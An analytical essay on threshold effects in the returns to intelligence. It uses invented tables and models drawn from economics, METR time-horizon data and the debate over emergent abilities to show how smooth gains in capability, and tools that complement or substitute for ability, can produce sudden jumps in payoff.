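# Threshold effects in the returns to intelligence: when more ability starts to pay, and how tools change the answer

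## What a return to intelligence is, and what counts as a threshold

The return to intelligence is the extra benefit that an animal, a person, an AI system or any other agent that pursues goals gets from being slightly more capable. More ability may bring almost no benefit over a wide range and then a great deal within a narrow one, which is a threshold. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, illustrates this with boats. Shipwrights improve their boats a little at a time, and for years the improvements bring perhaps some better fishing. Then a slightly better boat can reach the next island, and the value of a boat jumps because it now gives access to new land and new trading partners.

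The same question comes up in the study of human evolution, in economics and in forecasts about AI. Economists have long used "marginal returns" to mean what one more unit of labour, land or capital adds. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed applying the term to intelligence. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. Extra intelligence likewise does little where something else is in short supply, such as experimental data or the time a cell culture needs to grow.

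The payoff is V(c, T), where c is the agent's capability, or how well it performs cognitive tasks, and T is the tool stock, or all the tools already in the environment when the agent arrives. V is what the agent gains, whether in tasks completed, income, offspring or control over resources. The return to intelligence is the slope of V in c with T and the rest of the environment held fixed, written ∂V/∂c, or V(c + 1, T) − V(c, T) for a whole unit of capability. The environment has to be held fixed because, if abler people also tend to work in better-equipped offices, a plain comparison of incomes mixes the return to their ability with the value of the equipment.

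### Capability and tools

Many definitions of intelligence already include success. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a description of it as optimization power divided by resources used, so if two agents get the same result, the one that used fewer resources counts as more intelligent. Both definitions are reasonable, but neither works for capability, c. If we measured capability by what an agent achieves in its actual surroundings, we could never find a threshold, because capability and payoff would be the same quantity. Capability therefore has to mean performance on cognitive tasks under standard conditions, as in a test, and payoff has to be measured separately. Amodei's usage is close to this, since he means a general problem-solving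 ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

Definitions of a tool tend to be narrow. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes one from the study of animals, in which a tool is an external object that an animal uses to change another object more efficiently. The paper's own definition, for language models, covers computer programs that run outside the model and that the model calls by writing a command. The paper sorts these programs into those that perceive (a clock), act (a command that posts to a website) or compute (a calculator). It also distinguishes tools that make a task easier, such as a calculator for multiplication the model could attempt itself, from tools that add an ability the model lacks, such as a clock for telling the time.

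The value of a given level of ability also depends on things that both definitions leave out, such as a written recipe, a postal service or a court that enforces contracts. "Tool" therefore has to cover anything outside the agent that extends what it can do, including artefacts, software, recorded knowledge and institutions. Multiplication tables in a book are part of T, but learning them by heart adds to c.

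### Four shapes of the payoff curve

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 5 and payoff goes from 0 to 100 over that range. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways payoff could change as capability increases.

| Shape of V | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 0 | 40 | 65 | 82 | 93 | 100 |
| Linear | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Convex | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
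| Flat, then steep | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 53 | 100 |

On the diminishing curve, the first unit of capability adds 40 and the last adds only 7. Economists expect this shape wherever intelligence depends on another input that does not grow with it. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings working paper, models that input as physical capacity and finds that the marginal returns to intelligence level off no matter how fast AI grows.

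Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, in which the tasks that go badly hold back the whole. If machines become 1% better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. That share cannot exceed one, and it shrinks as machines improve because more of the budget then goes to the tasks that still need people. Starting from a share of one third, and with bottlenecks of a strength that Jones considers typical, even infinitely intelligent machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast. This limit assumes that machines take on no new tasks. If they also took over 90% of the tasks that people now do, the limit would rise to 225 times the current speed.

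On the linear curve, every unit of capability brings a return of 20. On the convex curve, the return grows steadily, from 4 for the first unit to 36 for the last. This can matter as much as any threshold, since the most capable agents pull far ahead. But a convex curve is not a threshold, because the return doesn't change sharply within any narrow range of capability. Someone who had observed only very weak and very strong agents might still mistake it for one.

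The last row does contain a threshold, because the rate of increase changes. Each unit of capability adds 2 to the payoff until capability reaches 3, and each unit after that adds 47. In the boat example, the payoff itself jumps. Once a boat can reach the island, a slightly better boat adds little, so the row would read something like 0, 2, 4, 94, 97, 100. Both patterns fit the definition of a threshold as a narrow range of capability across which the payoff, or its rate of increase, rises sharply.

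"Narrow" and "sharply" are matters of degree, and the curve need not have a break. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with Mount Everest, where every spot is almost level with the spot a millimetre away but the face is far too steep to ski down.

A threshold in c also depends on T. If the islanders find a rock with fresh water halfway across, a boat needs only half the range to make the crossing. In the last row of the table, a new tool might do enough of the task to move the steep part two units to the left. The payoff for an agent whose capability stays at 2 would then rise from 4 to 53.

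Prices can have the same effect. Jones derives the lowest productivity at which a laboratory should give a task to a machine as H × µ / w, where H is a person's productivity at the task, µ the cost of the machine and w the wage. If a person completes 10 analyses an hour for a wage of 50, and an hour of machine time costs 5, the machine must complete at least one analysis an hour. If machine time falls to 2.50, half an analysis an hour is enough. At that threshold, the person and the machine cost the same per analysis, so the work switches to the machine all at once, but the laboratory's saving starts at zero and grows as the machine becomes more productive.

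### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who expect AI to become powerful suddenly may have quite different events in mind.

One is a jump in capability itself, where c rises sharply from one system to the next. AI Impacts discusses a version in which intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it gets most of the ability at once. The group measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By that measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007.

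Another is a jump in payoff while capability rises smoothly, as with the boats. An argument from human evolution, as AI Impacts words it, leans this way. Humans are close to other hominids in evolutionary time and vastly more successful in certain ways, which suggests a discontinuity "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". (AI Impacts rates payoff thresholds as a weak reason to expect a jump around human-level AI.)

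The remaining possibility is growth that sustains itself because each improvement helps to produce the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats it as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Such growth doesn't require a jump at any point, since each step may be only slightly faster than the one before.

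Any of these can happen without the others. On the flat-then-steep curve, a system that jumps from 0 to 3 gains a payoff of 6, and hardly anyone outside the laboratory notices. A modest improvement from 3 to 4 then brings 47. Self-sustaining growth could occur even if the payoff curve were perfectly linear. The evidence for each also differs, since test scores over time are evidence about jumps in capability, whereas a payoff threshold shows up when agents of slightly different ability fare very differently in the same surroundings. A payoff threshold doesn't guarantee a sudden event, because V(c, T) does not include time as a variable. If capability took thirty years to go from 3 to 4, people would see a long boom.

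### Why one number for ability is a simplification

Treating c as a single quantity raises a problem of units and a problem of unevenness.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known single scale for AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As a model's index score rises, its expected score on each benchmark follows an S-curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

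Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the spacing between models comes from the S-curve the statisticians chose. On the usual curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. A differently shaped curve fits the data about as well but would space the models differently.

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale. One alternative to Epoch AI's index is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so progress that looks linear on the index looks exponential in minutes. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two successive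 versions of Anthropic's model, whose horizons at a 50% success rate were 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability directly, that one update would exceed all previous progress in AI. Human data raise the same problem. Where income or achievement seems to accelerate with IQ, the returns to intelligence may really be accelerating, or the IQ scale may compress large differences in ability at the top into a few points.

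Whether a payoff curve is linear or convex therefore depends partly on the units used for ability, and even a steep section flattens if the ability scale is stretched enough there. Statements that rely only on how agents rank in ability are safer. If a new tool lets agents profit who previously could not, it has lowered a threshold on any scale. If one payoff rises sharply across a group of agents while another barely changes, that contrast remains however their ability is rescaled.

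Uneven ability is a deeper problem, because it calls into question whether there is one thing to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and even within one area it can combine real insight with errors that few people would make. They think no better test could fix this, because there are very many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. For any formula that yields a single score, an equally plausible one yields a very different score. We can learn something about a person from a high IQ score because, in people, skill at the test's puzzles may go along with other abilities, but that link is missing for machines.

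Test results support them where people and machines are scored on the same scale. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single ranking can produce both results. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) fitted four scales instead. On scientific knowledge, the best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts. On one chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. Human experts still led on abstract puzzles. The details are uncertain, because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten statistical runs put even the average person ahead of the models on puzzles.

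A single number works much better for comparing AI models with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on the next. Researchers disagree about whether one factor is enough. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found a single general factor behind language models' scores and another that found three. Lewis's explanation is that human brains are built much alike and so are language models, so each group has a common axis, but the two axes match poorly. A single c is therefore a fair way to compare people with each other, or models with each other, but a threshold's position on the human axis is a poor guide to where an AI system will reach it. An employer who hires someone with a hard qualification takes many easier skills for granted, but would need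 to test an AI system for each of them.

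## How smooth gains in ability can produce sudden gains in payoff

Capability can improve in small, even increments while the payoff, V(c, T), stays near zero and then climbs steeply. This can happen when a task has many steps that must all succeed, when the harm from mistakes outweighs the value of the work, or when a new option has to beat one that already does the job. A chart can also show a jump only because of how people score results, even though nothing of value has changed.

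### Many steps that must all succeed

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes n of them with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step (p) | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% | 14 steps |
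| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

An agent that improves from 0.95 to 0.999 gains about 5 percentage points on a one-step task and 90 on a 100-step task.

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Let H be the number of steps at which the chance of success has dropped to s, so that p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). For p close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so at 50% success H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

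H grows faster and faster as accuracy rises, going from 3 to 7 between accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9, and from 7 to 14 between 0.9 and 0.95. Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as sharp once accuracy passes about 80%, but the formula has no threshold there or anywhere else. A threshold appears when the payoff depends on finishing a job of fixed length. On a 100-step job, the success rate goes from 10% to 90% as step accuracy rises from 97.7% to 99.9%. That is a rise of only about two percentage points, but it requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 22, and this factor is nearly the same for any long job. If developers halved the error rate every year, going from 10% to 90% success would take about four and a half years.

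The formula also explains how progress can seem to slow while models become more useful. If H starts at one step and doubles with each generation of models, step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Each gain is smaller than the last, and a test of short questions would show only these shrinking gains.

Sinha and colleagues then gave language models a task so simple that only its length could make it hard. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so a wrong total meant a mistake in execution. All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.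 At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the chance to fall that low. Larger models kept going for longer, even though most of the smaller ones did just as well on the first step.

Another test measured the longest list of numbers that a model could add up in a single response at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer immediately could not get past six. When they could reason in writing first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All three date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. If the chance of error were the same at every step and errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to step accuracies of 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. A difference in accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an 18-fold difference in length.

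### When accuracy changes or the agent corrects itself

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task, but in the running-total experiment it fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to vary how many were wrong. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had grown long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. But the more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and increasing model size did not fix this. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

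Data from more realistic tasks seem to point the other way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, records how often a system succeeds at tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to find the system's time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50% or 80%. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an AI agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits well, with an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in the METR results that *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites. Claude Opus 4.5 fits poorly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimate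 of its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant risk would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

Later analyses therefore used a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^κ), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, b sets the time scale, and κ determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton (2026) found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people, and that Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk.

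*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the curves cannot show whether agents become more reliable once they have settled into a task, because they pool tasks of unequal difficulty. If half of all tasks are easy, with a step accuracy of 0.999, and half are hard, with 0.9, overall success is 67% at 10 steps and 45% at 100. A single constant accuracy that gave 67% at 10 steps would give only 2% at 100. The agent seems to improve as it goes because it fails nearly all the hard tasks early on, but its accuracy never changes within any task. To distinguish this effect from real improvement, researchers have to run the same task many times.

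METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Independent errors at a uniform rate would not produce that pattern. For many tasks, success depended on whether the model could do the task at all.

The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent with a step accuracy of 99% catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can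 spoil correct answers. If the same agent also spoiled 1% of its correct steps while checking, its error rate would be 1.09%, slightly worse than the 1% without checking.

### What the newest time horizons add

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, it would have fallen from about 1.1% to 0.04% per minute of human work. A drop of roughly one percentage point would thus have extended the horizon from an hour to more than three working days. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

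The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Length also has a different meaning in METR's work than in the running-total experiment. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. By that rule, adding up a long list of numbers is not a long task either.

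Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a constant risk of failure should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that projections from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, since each is self-contained and a program can score the result.

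OpenAI's figures also fit the idea that tasks differ widely in difficulty. If the risk of failure were constant over time, agents that succeeded at 46% of three-hour tasks should succeed at only 21% of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI estimates 35%. By type of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company would therefore cross many thresholds at different times, even on tasks of the same length.

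### Mistakes that cost more than the work

A success rate of 50% is useful in some jobs and worthless in others. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's headline measure does not address reliable performance at all. Answering a similar question, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that it expects the same trend at higher reliability. Even if the trend is the same, the horizons would be far shorter. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. With the values of κ that Hamilton found for the best models, the 99% horizon would be between 1.4 and 15 minutes.

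How reliable an agent must be depends on how much is lost when it fails. Say success brings a gain B and failure causes a loss L. An agent with success rate q is worth using when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × L, which means that q must exceed L/(B + L). If the gain and the loss are both 100, the agent has to succeed more than 50% of the time. With the same gain, a loss of 900 raises that threshold to 90%, and a loss of 9,900 raises it to 99%. The payoff is zero up to the threshold, because the sensible choice is not to use the agent, and then rises with every gain in reliability.

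This requirement is harder to meet when a job has many steps. A 100-step job needs 99.3% accuracy on each step to succeed half the time, and 99.9% to succeed 90% of the time. If a failure loses nine times what a success earns, the job must succeed 90% of the time to break even, so an agent with 99.3% accuracy per step isn't worth using.

When little is lost in a failed attempt, the threshold can almost disappear. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. That helps only if a success is easy to recognise, as it is when a computer can check a mathematical proof.

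Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, uses driverless cars as an example of a task where failure is expensive in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a podcast interview. If a driverless car has 10 or 100 times as many accidents as a human driver, insuring it costs more than it saves in wages. To use invented prices, suppose a human driver costs 80 cents a mile in wages and 10 cents in insurance, for a total of 90 cents.

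| Accidents, compared with a human driver | Insurance per mile | Saving from replacing the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | $10.00 | −$9.10 |
| 10 times as many | $1.00 | −$0.10 |
| 9 times as many | $0.90 | $0.00 |
| 5 times as many | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| The same number | $0.10 | $0.80 |

Going from 100 times as many accidents to 10 times as many is a large technical improvement, but a taxi company would gain nothing from it. The much smaller step from 9 times to 5 times would save the company 40 cents a mile.

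An accident destroys other people's property as well as the car, and one person's mistake in a factory or office can likewise ruin colleagues' work. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes Autor's explanation that, in this model, the failure of any one step makes the whole production process fail. Expected output is the value of a perfect product multiplied by every worker's probability of doing the job properly. This is p^n again, except that p can differ from worker to worker.

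Ability is worth more in such a team when the rest of the team is good. Suppose ten people make a product worth 1 million if all ten succeed and nothing otherwise. Raising one person's reliability from 90% to 99% adds about 35,000 to its expected value if the other nine are at 90%, and about 82,000 if they are at 99%. Autor infers from this that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

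An individual's threshold comes from the cost of their colleagues, since the O-ring formula alone makes output rise in a straight line with that person's reliability. If the nine reliable colleagues cost 80,000 each, or 720,000 together, the project loses money unless the tenth person is at least 79% reliable, even if that person works for nothing. If the colleagues cost half as much, the threshold falls to 39%.

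Costly equipment has the same effect, and Shulman thinks it could one day shut people out of industrial work. A person in a clean room sheds skin cells, so the room would produce more with a robot in it. Economists usually expect weaker workers to find something useful to do, because stronger workers cannot do everything, but that may not hold when people reduce what the equipment produces. In a related model, from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026), work is a sequence of steps, and firms can hand a run of neighbouring steps to AI. A firm may then do best to give AI a step that people do better, because it sits in the middle of the run. The model also implies that the returns to better AI can follow a J-shaped path, where early improvements do little or even reduce productivity before the gains arrive.

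Shulman expects the obstacle to shrink as AI systems work more independently and get better at handling their own errors. Self-correction would make failures rarer and the remaining ones less damaging.

### An incumbent to beat

Digital cameras could take pictures for years before most people bought one. One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a newsletter post about AI, describes them as a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid. Within a couple of years they dominated the market.

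A steadily improving product can start selling suddenly because buyers compare it with what is already on sale. If a digital camera is worth D to a buyer and costs m, and a film camera is worth F and costs k, the buyer chooses the digital camera when D − m is greater than F − k. Until then, improving the digital camera brings its maker no sale. If all buyers were alike, digital cameras would go from no sales to the whole market at a single point.

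Real buyers switch at different resolutions, so sales rise more gradually. If 1,000 buyers' switching points are spread evenly between 1 and 3 megapixels, each gain of a tenth of a megapixel brings 50 more sales. If they all lie between 1.9 and 2.1, two such gains bring all 1,000. A sharp threshold therefore needs buyers with similar standards, or an incumbent product that sets one standard for everybody. The incumbent's maker can also move the threshold, for example by cutting prices.

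The camera case is only moderate evidence that crossing one level of quality caused the rush. Prices, memory cards and home computers presumably improved over the same years, and each would have helped digital cameras sell. The rise in sales is also better evidence of the makers' payoff than of the buyers'. Someone who switched just after the crossover got a camera barely better than the old one, much as the laboratory in Jones's model saves almost nothing when it first replaces a person with a machine.

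The same newsletter post has a smaller example, in which the alternative to AI was the writer's own labour. The writer asked GPT-4 to transcribe data from an old PDF and got nonsense. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it almost perfectly, and the writer planned to use AI for such work from then on, while still checking the results. A transcription with a mistake in every other row saves no time, because finding the mistakes takes as long as typing the table, but once errors are rare, checking is quicker than typing.

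The post's conclusion that AI progress is a series of thresholds and not a steady curve may be true of each task alone, but many small thresholds can add up to a smooth curve. If an economy contains 100 equally valuable tasks and AI overtakes people at a different level of capability in each, the total payoff rises in 100 small steps that together would look like a straight line. The total jumps only if many tasks share roughly the same threshold or one task is worth far more than the others.

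### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities in language models. On certain tasks, small models performed no better than chance, but models past a certain size or amount of computing power performed well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and some specialised coding tasks among the cases. If abilities really appeared this way, nobody could have predicted them from smaller models.

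Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A common rule gives a point only if the whole answer is exactly right. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole number right rises from about 11% to about 60%.

| Accuracy per digit | Average digits right, out of ten | Whole number right |
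|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last stays low and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1% of such numbers right will usually score zero, just like a model that cannot do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct next piece of text, most of the curves became smooth.

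They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist, and later work has looked for them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism and so uses only continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and the difference between probability distributions. Several of these changed abruptly at the same point, which the paper takes as a sign that the model had reorganised itself internally. An all-or-nothing score can't explain that result. But the models were small, and measures such as word length are only distantly related to what a model can earn. The result supports a jump in capability, at least on a small scale, but leaves open whether the payoff would jump as well.

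### Telling a real threshold from an artefact

The last column of the digit table uses the same formula as the 100-step task, p^n, but the first is the standard example of an illusory threshold and the second is a real mechanism. The shape of a curve therefore can't show whether a threshold is real. That depends on whether the test's scoring matches the practical value of the results. If the ten digits are a bank account number, getting nine right still sends the money to the wrong place or nowhere, so an all-or-nothing score describes the payoff accurately. If the ten items are sentences in a translation, nine good ones save the translator most of the work, so an all-or-nothing score would show a threshold that customers wouldn't notice.

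If rescoring with partial credit makes a jump disappear, capability rose smoothly, but the payoff may still have jumped. Researchers have to measure the payoff directly, in money, hours saved or finished jobs. They need enough agents near the supposed threshold, and enough trials to tell a 1% success rate from zero.

The most convincing way to check whether a threshold is real is to change the conditions. A real threshold should move in the direction the mechanism predicts when the task becomes shorter, failure does less harm or the incumbent raises its price. An artefact moves only when someone changes the scoring rule. Many banks, for instance, use account numbers with check digits, which let a computer reject most mistyped numbers before any money leaves. A clerk or program that gets one number in ten wrong then usually loses a few seconds on a second attempt instead of a payment, so accuracy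 that used to be ruinously low becomes good enough.

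## Tools that demand ability and tools that replace it

Check digits help a careless clerk more than a careful one. If the computer catches every mistyped account number, a clerk who gets ten in a hundred wrong avoids ten misdirected payments, while a clerk who gets one in a hundred wrong avoids only one. A statistics program, by contrast, helps someone who knows which test suits the data more than someone who doesn't, because the person who doesn't know just gets wrong answers faster.

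A tool's benefit to an agent of capability c is B(c) = V(c, T + tool) − V(c, T), the payoff with the tool minus the payoff without it. The tool is a complement if B rises with c and a substitute if B falls with c. A complement therefore makes the payoff curve steeper, which raises the return to intelligence, and a substitute makes it flatter. Some tools are complements at some levels of capability and substitutes at others. A phrasebook is useless to a traveller who cannot read, most useful to one who reads well but doesn't speak the language, and useless again to a fluent speaker.

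### Break-even ability

Suppose a tool brings a gain G when it works, a user of ability c gets it to work with probability g(c), and each attempt takes F in money, time or effort. An attempt brings g(c)G − F on average, so the tool is worth using only when g(c)G exceeds F. Break-even ability is the value of c at which g(c) = F/G.

Suppose a program helps shop managers forecast sales. Each forecast costs 50 in fees and staff time, and a correct one saves 100 in unsold stock, so a manager has to be right more than half the time to come out ahead. If managers with an ability of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 succeed 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, respectively, the break-even ability is 3. Managers below that level do best not to use the program. Its benefit is therefore zero up to an ability of 3 and then rises, which is a flat-then-steep threshold.

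A simpler interface, a lower cost or a larger gain can each move the break-even point from 3 to 2. In the table, the simpler interface lets every manager do as well as a manager one unit more able did before, and raises the best from 95% to 99%.

| Version of the program | Break-even ability | Net gain at c = 3 | Net gain at c = 4 | Net gain at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (gain 100, cost 50) | 3 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
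| Simpler interface | 2 | 30 | 45 | 49 |
| Cost cut to 20 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| Gain raised to 250 | 2 | 75 | 150 | 187.50 |

Each change produces the same new break-even point, but the benefits are spread differently across managers. The simpler interface adds 30 for a manager with ability 3 and only 4 for one with ability 5, so it substitutes for ability. The price cut adds 30 for both. The larger gain adds 75 for the first manager and 142.50 for the second, so it widens the gap between them.

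Costly mistakes raise break-even ability, just as they raise the success rate an AI agent needs. If a wrong forecast also spoils goods worth 100, the manager must be right more than 75% of the time instead of 50%, and break-even ability rises from 3 to almost 4.

A tool that does the whole job for anyone is worth using only up to a certain level of ability, instead of only above one. If it works 90% of the time, costs 20 per use and does a job worth 100, it pays only for people who would succeed less than 70% of the time on their own. As the tool improves, more capable people start to use it too.

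### One tool, several tasks

Whether a calculator helps weak or strong students more depends on the task. If one student multiplies large numbers correctly by hand 40% of the time and another 95%, both will get about 99% right with a calculator, so the weaker student gains 59 percentage points and the stronger one 4. But to find out which of two loans is cheaper, they have to set up the right sum before working it out, and the calculator only helps with the second step. Suppose the weak student sets up the sum correctly 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the sum is long enough that both slip up half the time by hand. A calculator that removes all the slips then raises the weak student's success from 5% to 10% and the strong student's from 45% to 90%.

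The loan example generalizes to any task that needs two skills. If the user gets the first part right with probability u and the second with probability v, the probability of success without the tool is u × v. A tool that does the second part perfectly raises that probability by u × (1 − v). This benefit rises with u and falls with v, so the tool complements the first skill and replaces the second. Whether it favours abler people overall depends on which skill differs more among its users.

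A library can replace ability or demand it, depending on the question. A reader who wants the boiling point of ethanol can look it up instead of remembering it, which helps a beginner but not a chemist who already knows the figure. When the answer is scattered across a dozen books that contradict each other, the chemist gains far more than the beginner, who may not recognise the relevant pages. A good catalogue makes books easier to find, which lowers the ability at which a library becomes worth using, but it does little for someone who cannot read them.

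With a programming language, most of the effort comes before the first use. If a person expects to write n programs, the condition becomes n × g(c) × G > F, where F is now the time it takes to learn the language. If learning takes 200 hours, a working program saves two hours and half the programs work, the learner has to write 200 programs to get the time back. An abler learner who needs only 100 hours, and whose programs work 80% of the time, breaks even after 63. For a job that needs 100 such programs, learning the language would save time overall only for the abler learner.

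### A checker for mathematical proofs

Lean is a language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every logical step. OpenAI's models used it in October 2026 for their proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the written proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day.

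Lean replaces the ability needed to check a proof. Experts can take months or years to check a new proof, according to Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026), but anyone can run a finished Lean file. People who could never have followed the argument gain the most. Authors without a reputation gain too. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can verify every result they need, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. A Lean proof gives them a reason to build on a stranger's work.

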